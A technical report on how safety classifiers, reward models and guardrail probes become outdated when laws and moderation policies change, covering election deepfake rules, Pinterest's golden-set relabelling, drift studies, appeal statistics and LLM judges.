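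The court left the law in force because Franson had waited 16 months to sue. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the plaintiffs, says in its account of *Kohls v. Ellison* that the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp., the company behind the social network X. A judge dismissed part of that challenge in December 2025, as FindLaw reports, but the rest continues.

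Minnesota has also changed when its election deepfake law applies. According to a Minnesota House of Representatives summary, the original 2023 law covered the 90 days before an election, so for November 2026 it would have applied from 5 August. In the current text, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, the start depends on nominating conventions and absentee voting instead. A system with the 2023 dates written into its code would therefore be out of date, even if its classifier recognised every deepfake.

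Courts have blocked other laws entirely. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). In January 2026 another judge permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing its election deepfake law (Bloomberg Government, *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*, 2026).

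Most of the remaining laws exempt platforms, so a platform's classifier needs to apply them only if the platform's own policy does. A platform that chooses to follow them will have to label this year's adverts with little guidance from the courts. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026), a law firm's overview, reports that the first complaint under Colorado's law has a hearing on 17 November, two weeks after the election.

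### What AI developers planned for the 2026 midterms

AI assistants can also answer voting questions incorrectly, because registration deadlines and polling places differ between states and can change during a campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI both addressed this by directing users to current information outside the model.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) states that its assistant Claude should answer political questions accurately and impartially. When US users ask about voter registration, polling places or election dates, Claude shows a banner directing them to TurboVote, a service run by the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* adds that Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections.

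OpenAI went further and put the information in ChatGPT's answers. In 2024, ChatGPT had directed people who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org (OpenAI, 2024). For 2026, OpenAI used data from Democracy Works, which compiles the data with state and local election officials and monitors changes throughout the election period. OpenAI announced on 20 October that this was working in the United States across languages (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). OpenAI also arranged to use the Associated Press for election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

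These arrangements keep the facts current but do not update a reward model. Suppose annotators in 2024 preferred answers that gave 5 November as election day. A reward model trained on their choices may still score answers with that date higher in 2026, when the election is on 3 November. If the annotators had instead been shown the official record with each pair of answers and chosen the answer that matched it, the reward model could learn to compare an answer with whatever record it receives. It would then need the current record each time it scored an answer.

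OpenAI and Anthropic also now both depend on Democracy Works for election information. When the organisation announced its partnership with OpenAI, its chief executive said that such information "changes rapidly". If Democracy Works missed a changed deadline, ChatGPT could repeat the mistake and Claude's banner could direct people to the same wrong date.

### Harms that had no category

The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. Minnesota already has a law against "nudification", the use of AI to make a person in an ordinary photograph appear naked. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to one. It was enacted on 7 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August, giving developers 86 days to prepare. X.AI, which makes the assistant Grok, sued five days before it took effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt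 to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) that a court has twice refused to suspend the law, most recently in September.

The sexual content category that many image classifiers already have may miss this harm, because it usually measures how explicit an image is. Part of Minnesota's definition, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) quotes in a court filing, concerns whether a viewer would believe that the intimate part belongs to an identifiable individual. A fake nude image of a private citizen and a genuine photograph of an adult performer may get the same score for nudity, and on a platform that allows adult content, the classifier would then let both through.

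The law also applies to the tools that make these images, so a developer has to recognise a prohibited request before any image exists. At that point, the only evidence may be a holiday photograph and a short instruction. The training data for a classifier of finished images doesn't include that combination. For this harm, the team needs to collect a different kind of input as well as new labels.

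Emotional reliance on chatbots was even harder to fit into existing categories. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It defined such reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment.

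Each message may look harmless on its own. A user might write that nobody else listens to them, and the assistant might reply that it is always there to talk. An annotator who sees only that exchange could reasonably prefer this warm reply to one that suggests calling a friend. If the user has sent similar messages every night for a month and stopped seeing friends, the preference should probably reverse. A reward model that scores replies without that history will give the warm reply the same score in both cases. OpenAI's definition therefore adds a category to the list and also changes how much of a conversation annotators and models have to see.

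Experts can also disagree about how to apply the definition. In OpenAI's work on mental health and emotional reliance, clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Some apparent classifier errors on a new harm may therefore come from a boundary that experts have not settled.

### What adding a category involves

The history of Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, shows how much of an old dataset a new list of harms can affect. Meta released the first version in December 2023 with six categories. Llama Guard 3, released in July 2024, used a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added a category for the abuse of tools that run code. Comparing the names and definitions gives roughly this picture:

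| Category in the first version | Closest of the 13 hazards | What happens to the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Usable if the definitions match |
| Violence and hate | Violent crimes; hate | Someone must decide which applies |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation | Someone must decide which applies |
| Guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; criminal planning | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons | Someone must sort the items again |
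| None | Defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; elections | Examples may be among the items labelled safe |

A program can update the labels when a category is renamed, but when a category is split, annotators have to reread its items because the old label doesn't show which new category applies. An item labelled "violence and hate", for example, may threaten someone, demean a group or do both. Annotators can skip items outside the affected categories.

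The last row of the table is the most troublesome. An answer that gave reckless medical advice might not have violated anything on the first list, so an annotator would have marked it safe. A classifier trained on that label learns that such advice is acceptable, which is worse than learning nothing about it.

Suppose the old data contain 500 answers of this kind, all marked safe, and a team adds 200 new examples marked as violating. If the model cannot distinguish the old answers from the new ones, it will learn to score them all at about 0.29 (200/700), and a threshold of 0.5 would still let them all through. The team has to find the 500 old answers and relabel or remove them before the new examples can have their full effect.

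Llama Guard is a policy-conditioned classifier, so a developer can add a category to its list without retraining the model. However, the model may have seen no examples that fit the new definition, and its training on the old labels may still bias it towards "safe".

Training examples alone don't prepare a classifier to judge some categories of harm. Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, covered only 11 of the 13 hazards. Meta left out elections and defamation because judging them requires current facts and a way to check whether an answer is true. Llama Guard 3 added both, but Meta warned that they may require up-to-date knowledge the model lacks. Its elections category covers false information about when, where and how to vote. A classifier can learn to recognise a sentence that states a polling date, but it needs the official calendar to tell whether the date is right.

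### A switch or a definition

For a dated rule, a team can keep the dates in a table, just as it could keep the emergency status for Meta's COVID-19 rules, and often leave the classifier alone. The model only has to answer a question that does not depend on the calendar, such as whether a video is a realistic fake of a candidate. If D(x) is 1 when video x is such a fake, and W(j, t) is 1 when date t falls within the window of jurisdiction j, the system flags the video when

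D(x) × W(j, t) = 1

Each row of the table needs a jurisdiction, a start date, an end date and any exceptions for labels or sponsors. An editor switches off a row when a court blocks its law, and changes the two dates when a legislature moves the window.

This works only if annotators answer the question about the video all year round. If they record only whether the platform removed it, every deepfake published outside a window enters the training data as acceptable, and D(x) becomes unreliable by the time the next window opens. The system also cannot determine a sponsor's intent, which several of these laws require, so it can find videos that may break the law, but a person has to judge intent.

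When a harm is newly recognised, the team has no existing rule to activate. Someone first has to write a definition that says what counts, what does not, and how much context an annotator should see. Annotators then use it to label a small set of cases, including harmless ones that look similar, such as a medical image for nudification or a lonely user who is also making plans with friends. Their disagreements show where the definition needs another sentence. It makes sense to search the old "safe" examples and train the model on the new category only after this work is done.

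The EU ban needs a start date in the system, as well as a definition and examples of the banned content. An engineer can enter the date, 2 December 2026, in a few minutes. If the team has no definition or examples by then, the new category will take effect but the classifier will not be able to recognise it.

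## Measuring a rule change by relabelling a fixed test set

After a rule changes, a team needs to find out how many of its classifier's judgements the change made wrong. The most direct way is to use a golden set, a fixed test set whose expert labels are treated as correct. Experts relabel the same items under the new policy, and the items whose correct label changes form the policy delta. A classifier frozen under the old policy will tend to get those items wrong.

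*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform does this for its human reviewers and its language models.

### The procedure at Pinterest

Pinterest's policy experts write the rules, and trained specialists label the golden set and settle disputed items. The set is small because the specialists' labels are expensive. Ordinary reviewers and language models can label far more content for less money, but they are less reliable, so Pinterest tests them against the golden set instead of building it from their labels.

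When a policy changes, Pinterest works in this order:

1. The specialists relabel the existing golden set under the new policy, and Pinterest keeps the old labels beside the new ones.
2. Pinterest compares the two labels of each item and counts how many items moved from each old label to each new one. A flow diagram shows the result.
3. Pinterest scores every labeller, from a single reviewer to a language model with a particular prompt, against the new labels only.

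The comparison comes before anyone rewrites a prompt or retrains a reviewer, so the policy's owners can see how much the policy changes before the change affects enforcement.

All of this depends on good records. Pinterest ties each label to one version of the policy and never edits that version afterwards. If someone corrected the policy text in place, nobody could tell whether a label from March followed the March wording or a later one. Pinterest also publishes each release of the golden set as a fixed copy. A companion paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), adds that Pinterest periodically adds new labels to past data so that figures from before and after a change stay comparable.

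Violations are rare, so a random sample would add few of them to the golden set. Pinterest therefore takes candidates from several sources, including user reports. A model then uses a numerical summary of each image to estimate how likely the image is to belong to the existing golden set. Pinterest prioritizes images with low estimates so that the specialists spend their time on content the set lacks.

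To check the golden set, Pinterest sorts images into 256 clusters of visually similar images and calculates the set's semantic coverage, the share of clusters with at least one image in the set. A single image is enough to cover a cluster, so a set can have high coverage and still contain very few examples of something common.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform has a golden set of 1,000 images, half of which violate its old policy. The new policy adds one ban and one exemption, and the specialists' new labels compare with the old ones like this:

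| | Allowed under the new policy | Violating under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed under the old policy | 470 | 30 |
| Violating under the old policy | 70 | 430 |

The delta contains 100 images, so its share d is 0.10. The totals alone would hide most of the change, because the number of violating images falls only from 500 to 460. A classifier that still follows the old policy will wrongly flag the 70 newly allowed images and miss the 30 newly banned ones.

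Now suppose the classifier had an accuracy a of 0.90 under the old policy. In terms of accuracy, the earlier formula for a frozen classifier with two labels and evenly spread errors is

new accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

which here gives 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. The classifier is right about 810 of the unchanged images and 10 of the changed ones. With more than two labels the result can be lower, because an answer that was wrong under the old policy may also be wrong under the new one.

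The estimate of d has a sampling error. If the 1,000 images are a random sample of the content that interests the team, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Any figure for the changed images alone is much rougher, because there are only 100 of them. If a classifier gets 50 of them right, the margin on that 50% is about ten points.

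### Why changed items are not typical

The errors are rarely spread so evenly. Many policy edits add an exemption or widen a definition, which moves the boundary slightly and changes the labels of images close to it. The classifier probably already found many of those images difficult.

If a_c is the classifier's old accuracy on the changed images alone, the formula becomes

new accuracy = a + d(1 − 2a_c)

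With a = 0.90 and d = 0.10, overall accuracy falls to 0.82, as before, if the classifier labelled 90% of the changed images correctly under the old policy. It falls only to 0.88 if the classifier labelled 60% of them correctly. If the classifier labelled half of them correctly, overall accuracy stays at 0.90, although the classifier is wrong on half of them under the new policy. Overall accuracy can therefore stay high even when the classifier has not adapted to the change at all.

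A complete reversal can have the opposite effect. When Meta stopped removing the claim that COVID-19 is man-made, the affected posts included plain statements of the claim, which a good classifier would have recognised easily. a_c is then close to 1, and accuracy in the example would fall to 0.80, lower than the simple formula predicts.

Some evidence suggests that policy edits mostly matter near a boundary. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports on two models given increasingly detailed instructions for moderating posts on the social network Bluesky. Most of their labels stayed the same, and those that changed tended to move to a related label, such as a different kind of adult content. But these were changes in the models' answers, and the correct labels may not follow the same pattern.

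In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a more direct test from 265 images. Nearly every image appears with both a policy that allows it and one that blocks it. Each model read the policy along with the image. Six specialised safety models averaged between 47% and 53% accuracy, while people averaged 89%.

A model that ignored the policy and gave each image one fixed answer would also be right about half the time, so these results don't show that images near a boundary are simply too hard for the models. Song and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards a model only for handling these flips correctly. The same six models averaged between 2 and 11 out of 100, which suggests they often gave the same answer regardless of the policy. Either way, a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor guide to its accuracy on changed items.

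A team with both sets of labels can run the classifier on the changed images and calculate a_c from the results, rather than make assumptions about it.

### From the golden set to real traffic

A delta of 10% in the golden set does not mean that 10% of the platform's content needs a different label. Pinterest deliberately includes more rare and borderline content than its users normally see. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions. Let P_D(j) be the share of the golden set in cluster j, P_prod(j) the share of live traffic in that cluster, and M(j) the average of the two. Then

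JSD = ½ Σ P_D(j) log₂(P_D(j)/M(j)) + ½ Σ P_prod(j) log₂(P_prod(j)/M(j))

where each sum runs over all the clusters. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cluster in common. Suppose borderline images make up 40% of the golden set but only 5% of traffic, and ordinary images make up the rest. Treating these as two clusters gives a divergence of 0.14. This is a warning that percentages from the golden set don't apply to traffic, but it does not convert one into the other.

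The conversion needs weights. Suppose that 90 of the 400 borderline images changed label, along with 10 of the 600 ordinary ones. That is 22.5% of the borderline images and about 1.7% of the ordinary ones, so the estimate for traffic is

0.05 × 22.5% + 0.95 × 1.7% ≈ 2.7%

The ten ordinary images account for more than half of this figure. Each one adds about 0.16 points, so it would be worth having a second specialist check all ten.

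Dobi and colleagues use a more general method to estimate what share of views goes to violating content, and a team can adapt it to the delta. If item i had a known probability p_i of entering the sample and received C_i views, it gets the weight C_i/p_i. With z_i = 1 for items whose label changed and 0 for the rest,

share of views affected = Σ (C_i/p_i) z_i / Σ (C_i/p_i)

An item that was unlikely to enter the sample gets more weight because it represents many similar items that were not sampled. The weight also includes the number of views because a post that a million people saw affects more users than one that nobody opened. A team that wants to measure the share of posts instead can leave out C_i and use 1/p_i.

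Many golden sets have no reliable p_i, particularly if staff added items from user reports or picked them to fill gaps. The team can then weight by group, as in the example, but must assume that the golden-set images in each group resemble those in traffic. Relabelling a separate random sample of traffic is safer. Dobi and colleagues do something similar to estimate the error rates of their labelling model. They warn that a conveniently chosen test set gives misleading rates if, for example, the hardest items are also the riskiest.

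Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues express the loss as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each item. In the example, the 1,000 images give about the same precision as 660 equally weighted ones. The margin on the 2.7% estimate is roughly 1.2 percentage points, so the change affects between 1.5% and 3.9% of the team's traffic.

### When everyone still applies the old rule

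After relabelling, Pinterest checks whether labellers agree with each other as well as whether they are right. For agreement it uses Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two review teams label the 1,000 images, each marks half of them as violating, and they agree on 950. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.90, which is high.

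If the two teams agree with each other but both score only 82% against the new labels, they are making the same mistakes. Tian and colleagues interpret high agreement with low correctness as a possible sign that labellers have systematically misunderstood the policy, and suggest broad retraining on the relevant part. Just after a rule change, both teams are most likely still applying the old rule.

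The delta makes this easy to check. When there are only two labels, every wrong answer on an image whose label changed is the answer the old policy required. If the teams' errors are mostly in the delta, they haven't adopted the new rule. If most of the errors are on images whose labels stayed the same, the teams have misunderstood something else. The same check works for a classifier and a review team, which may well share an outdated rule if the classifier learned from that team's decisions.

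Low agreement suggests that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. More training won't help if the policy's wording can be read two ways.

Kappa can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Nearly all the agreed answers were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. In an adjusted version of the data, with the same 88% agreement but about as many agreed "no" answers as "yes" answers, kappa was 0.77.

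A balanced golden set mostly avoids this problem, but it returns when a team looks only at the newly banned images. Suppose two teams each mark 29 of the 30 as allowed and a different one as violating. They agree on 28 images, all wrongly, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Plain percentage agreement is more useful here. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists Gwet's AC1 as less sensitive to imbalance and recommends other measures for comparing more than two labellers, since Cohen's kappa handles only two.

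An overall score against the new labels can hide that a labeller has become worse at rules that didn't change, if it has improved enough on the changed items. In the example, the old classifier correctly labels 810 images whose rule stayed the same and 10 whose rule changed. Suppose an updated version gets 770 and 80 right. Its overall accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.85, but it makes 130 mistakes on images whose rule stayed the same, up from 90. Tian and colleagues argue that the overall score is enough to reveal this kind of decline, but here the score rises. It is better to report the two groups separately, using the new labels for both.

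Pinterest's published results don't establish how well the procedure works after a rule change. Pinterest was testing its own system, and it reports only differences from the score of a single non-expert reviewer on adult content. A majority vote of three reviewers was 3.6 points more accurate than that reviewer. GPT-5, with a prompt meant to balance the two kinds of error, was 0.9 points more accurate, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. Because Pinterest does not publish the single reviewer's score, an outsider cannot tell whether these labellers are right 75% or 95% of the time. The comparison also covers only one set of labels, so it does not show how anyone's score changed when the policy changed.

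### How the delta can be wrong

Some labels change when experts relabel a set even if the rule has not. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, included 80 hidden repeats to test two annotators' consistency. One gave the same label again to 61 items and the other to 67. Trained moderators applying a written policy ought to be steadier than people judging prose, but even a small amount of inconsistency affects the delta. If specialists change 3% of labels for no reason connected with the policy, a true delta of 10% will appear as

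0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 12.4%

and 27 of the 124 apparent changes in a set of 1,000 will be false.

A team can estimate this background rate by asking the specialists to relabel a random sample of the set under the old policy, without seeing the old labels. If a share n of the new labels differ from the old ones, and differences are equally likely in either direction, the corrected delta is (observed share − n)/(1 − 2n). In the example, (0.124 − 0.03)/0.94 gives back 0.10. This is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Dobi and colleagues use to adjust for errors in a language model's labels.

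The background rate also includes old labels that were wrong from the start, a particular risk when a team has taken its golden set from somewhere else. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), on Google's image safety classifier, shows images that an existing dataset had labelled as violence, sexual content or illegal activity but that did not violate Google's own policy. If a team adopted such a dataset without relabelling it first, its "delta" would include the difference between two organisations' rules as well as the change in its own.

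For each changed label, the specialist should name the clause of the new policy that caused the change. If no clause explains it, the team has probably found a mistake in the old label. This check takes little time for 100 images, but it won't find labels that should have changed but didn't.

Song and colleagues went further and recorded the facts behind each label. Three models answered factual questions about every image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or had a medical setting, and a program applied the policy to the majority answers. When the policy changes, a team can recalculate every label from these records, provided the new rule depends only on recorded facts. The results still need checking, because human auditors accepted 95% of the labels, and a 5% error rate is large compared with a delta of 10%.

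Specialists may also disagree about what the new policy means, though practice and discussion help. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), average agreement between annotators of posts from Myanmar rose from about 69% to 93% over four rounds with peer feedback. But as James points out, agreement shows only that annotators are consistent, and discussion can lead a group to adopt the same misreading. The policy's owner should decide the disputed cases and, if the wording caused the dispute, issue a new version.

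A high overall agreement rate can hide these disputes. Lu and colleagues, whose policy change altered 10,000 of 50,000 labels, had their moderators redo annotations unless agreement in a double-blind check exceeded 95%. Even at that threshold, if all the remaining disagreement fell on the posts whose labels changed, up to a quarter of those posts could still be in dispute. Agreement on the changed posts should therefore be reported separately.

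A delta of zero is misleading if the golden set contains none of the newly regulated content. A set collected before "nudification" apps became common might include medical images, adult performers and holiday photographs, but no fake nudes of private people. Specialists could relabel the whole set under a new ban on such fakes without changing any labels. Measuring semantic coverage might not reveal the gap, since fake and real nudes can fall in the same visual cluster.

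Random sampling does not solve this for rare harms. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen posts changes label, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is 3,000 posts a day on a platform that receives a million. Before relabelling, the team should search for content that the new clause covers and for harmless content that looks similar. The specialists then need to label these additions under both policies, because an item without an old label cannot count towards the delta. The team should also report the additions separately, or they will inflate d.

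## Watching for stale judgements in daily use

Relabelling a golden set measures the effect of a known rule change, but it takes experts' time, so a team can do it only occasionally. Between those reviews, the team monitors the running system through incoming content, scores, user complaints and small samples of decisions. Incoming content is the easiest of these to watch, but it can't reveal standard drift.

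### Why watching the content is not enough

When a platform redefines political advertising, the next day's adverts may look just like the previous day's, so a program that compares them finds no difference. Standards for newspaper comments can also change while readers write the same things as before. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) gives the examples of a new regulation on hate speech and a manager's decision to change how readily moderators restrict comments.

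Watching a frozen classifier's output doesn't reveal a changed standard either. Its score f(x) depends only on the post x, so if the mix of posts stays the same, so does the mix of scores, including the share of posts flagged and the average confidence. To detect the change, a monitor needs information based on the new rule, from a person who applies it or a model that has been given it.

People sometimes react to a rule change by posting more of what it now allows, and a content monitor might detect the increase. But the increase could come weeks later or not at all.

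### How classifiers have aged

Most of the evidence on ageing classifiers concerns content drift. For *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, Müller and Salathé (2020) collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020. Annotators labelled a random 11,893 of them as positive, neutral or negative towards vaccines. Müller and Salathé divided these into 13 periods of 90 days. They trained each model on 1,600 tweets from four consecutive periods, then tested it on tweets from the last of those four periods and from every later one.

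Each model's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over the three labels. The oldest version of FastText, a simple model, soon lost 5–10% of its initial score. It recovered fully in autumn 2019, then dropped by about 20% in early 2020, when COVID-19 arrived. BERT, a larger language model, scored higher throughout but lost a similar proportion.

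A team that tested the old model in autumn 2019, a few months before its worst failure, would have found it performing as well as when it was new. Müller and Salathé attribute this recovery to a run of tweets that were easy to classify. A good result at one review is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform over the next few months.

The old model's errors also skewed toward positive sentiment. By the end of the study, the FastText model trained in August 2018 put average sentiment about 0.3 points too high on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with models retrained every 90 days, and it missed the decline during the pandemic. The models lost the most accuracy on anti-vaccine tweets, which were the rarest. Harmful posts are usually rare too, so an overall accuracy figure could hide the same problem in a safety classifier.

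This study looked at opinions and had no standard of harm that could change, so it is best read as evidence of content drift. Müller and Salathé warn that the two kinds of drift are very hard to separate in practice. Annotators also agreed with each other less in mid-2020 than in 2019, so noisier labels may explain part of the drop.

Justen and colleagues studied moderation directly, using 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year, and another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. They tested both on the last eight months, with these F1 scores:

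| Test month | Trained on the first year | Trained on the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The gap widened in March, when the pandemic brought new vocabulary. The word "corona", which the older training data did not contain, appeared 3,019 times in March and April. But the classifier trained on the whole period also lost 0.121 between November and June, about two-thirds as much as the older classifier. Only a third of its training comments came from the test months, so it was partly out of date too. The later comments may also have been harder to judge.

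The labels in this study were the moderators' own decisions. If they became stricter in 2020 about, say, comments blaming a group for the virus, the results would include some standard drift along with the content drift. The newspaper could have checked for this by asking its moderators to rejudge a few hundred comments from 2018.

Justen and colleagues also divided the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on later comments but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so a recent classifier's training data already contains most of the old words. A team that tests its classifier on archived posts may therefore overestimate how well it will perform on next month's posts.

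Random test sets can mislead in a similar way. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, compared random splits of five collections of social media posts with splits by date. On one Twitter collection, a model was 83.8% accurate when the test posts were chosen at random, but only 41.5% accurate when it was trained on the oldest posts and tested on the newest. On a collection from the Chinese network Weibo, another model's accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 94.6%. This is also content drift, because the rumours changed while the task stayed the same.

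Even a monitor that looks for new words can miss content drift. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, started with more than 20,000 candidate terms and compiled a list of 19 English words that have both ordinary and derogatory meanings. They give the example of "snowflake", which has become a political insult but still describes the weather. Counting unfamiliar words would have caught "corona", but it would miss the new use of "snowflake" because the word was already familiar.

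None of these four studies kept the content fixed while changing the rule, which Lu and colleagues did with their Xiaohongshu posts. The four studies are good evidence that classifiers need regular checks, but they don't show how quickly standard drift makes a classifier wrong, which depends on when the policy's owner changes the rule.

### Appeals and user reports

When a platform relaxes a rule but its classifier keeps removing posts that are now allowed, some of the people affected will appeal. A team can track the number of appeals and the share in which a reviewer restores the post.

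Suppose a classifier removes 10,000 posts a week, 500 of them wrongly. If 10% of people appeal a wrong removal and 2% appeal a correct one, the platform receives 240 appeals and upholds 50, or 21%. A new exemption then makes another 1,500 of each week's removals wrong. Appeals rise to 360, and reviewers who know the new rule uphold 200 of them, or 56%.

If the reviewers still apply the old rule, they uphold only the original 50 appeals, and the share upheld falls to 14%. The classifier would appear to have improved in the week it went out of date. The number of appeals still rises by half, so a team should track that number as well as the share. It should preferably track both for each clause of the policy, because one small exemption may barely affect the totals.

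Appeals don't help identify stale judgements when a platform bans something new. Nobody appeals when their post stays up, so in the example the figures would remain at 240 appeals and 21% even if the classifier missed every newly banned post. Reports from other users can catch some of these posts, but people also report posts that they merely dislike.

Staffing also affects the figures. During the pandemic, Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity, so the number of posts it restored depended partly on how many reviewers were working. Reward models have no appeals, since users see the assistant's answer but not its score.

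### Disagreement with a second judge

A team can also give a language model the current policy and ask it to judge a sample of the frozen classifier's decisions. Unlike a content monitor, this judge has information about the new rule. To check a reward model, the team can have the judge read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the answer in each pair that fits the policy better. The team then counts how often the reward model ranks a pair the other way round.

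The judge also makes mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, gave a written policy to GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and compared its labels with human ones on two public datasets. The labels matched on 91.9% of 16,422 items in one dataset and 93.0% of 11,708 in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the written policy and the datasets' own rules.

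Some disagreement is therefore normal even when the classifier is up to date. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of items and the judge on a share j, there are two labels, and their errors are independent, then

share of disagreements = e(1 − j) + j(1 − e)

With e = 5% and j = 8%, they disagree on 12.2% of items. If a rule change raised the classifier's error rate to 23%, as in the example at the start of this report, disagreement would rise to 27.3%, which is easy to notice.

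A smaller change is much harder to detect. If the new rule affects 2.7% of traffic, the classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 7.4% and disagreement rises from 12.2% to 14.2%. With 2,000 items before the change and 2,000 after it, the margin of error on the rise in disagreement is about 2.1 percentage points, so the team could easily miss it.

It is more efficient to have the judge label the same items under the old and new policies and send experts the ones where its answers differ. Some answers will differ by chance, so the team should also run the judge twice under the old policy to see how often that happens.

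All of this assumes the judge applies the new clause. In tests by Song and colleagues, six specialised safety models were right only about half the time when the policy for an image changed. A judge with that weakness would keep agreeing with the frozen classifier, so the disagreement rate would stay flat even though the classifier was out of date. Before relying on a judge, a team should test it on golden set items whose correct label is known to have changed.

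Even a capable judge model may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, particularly if the two learned from similar data. Experts should therefore check a few of the items on which the models agree, as well as those on which they differ.

### Regular samples labelled by experts

The most direct evidence of stale judgements comes from having experts label a random sample of recent decisions under the current policy. Müller and Salathé consider some new labelling unavoidable in practice, and Justen and colleagues say that nearly all methods of adapting to drift need it.

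The sample has to include posts that the classifier left up. Many moderation systems send people only the posts that a model has flagged, so reviewers don't see what it missed. When removals are rare, a purely random sample contains too few of them. If the classifier removes 1% of posts, a sample of 400 contains only about four removed posts. It is better to sample removed and remaining posts separately, then weight each group's error rate by its share of traffic.

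Small samples detect large changes but not small ones. If experts review 400 decisions a week and find errors in 5% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 2.1 points, so one week's sample can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 7%. Combining four weeks of samples reduces the margin to 1.1 points, but by then the classifier may have been making the extra errors for a month.

A random sample, like a golden set, can miss rare harms completely. The team should therefore also search for content covered by a new clause, starting on the day the policy takes effect. Checks on a fixed schedule are more useful for changes that nobody announced.

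### When the threshold stops working

A team can also compare the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones. If the classifier is frozen, a shift in scores means that the content has changed. But some classifiers depend on another model, and an update to that model can also shift the scores.

A guardrail probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of an assistant's language model, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Developers choose a threshold for the probe, such as the score that only 1% of safe prompts reach. If they then replace the language model, the probe keeps its weights and threshold but receives different numbers for the same prompt, with no change in the harm standard.

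Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 tests on pairs of public models. In the worst case, replacing the original version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the version trained to follow instructions raised the share of safe prompts that the probe flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%.

AUROC, a common measure of quality, barely changed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and didn't move by more than that in any of the 18 tests. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though more safe prompts then reach the threshold.

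A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the scores of safe prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of them that the probe flags is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

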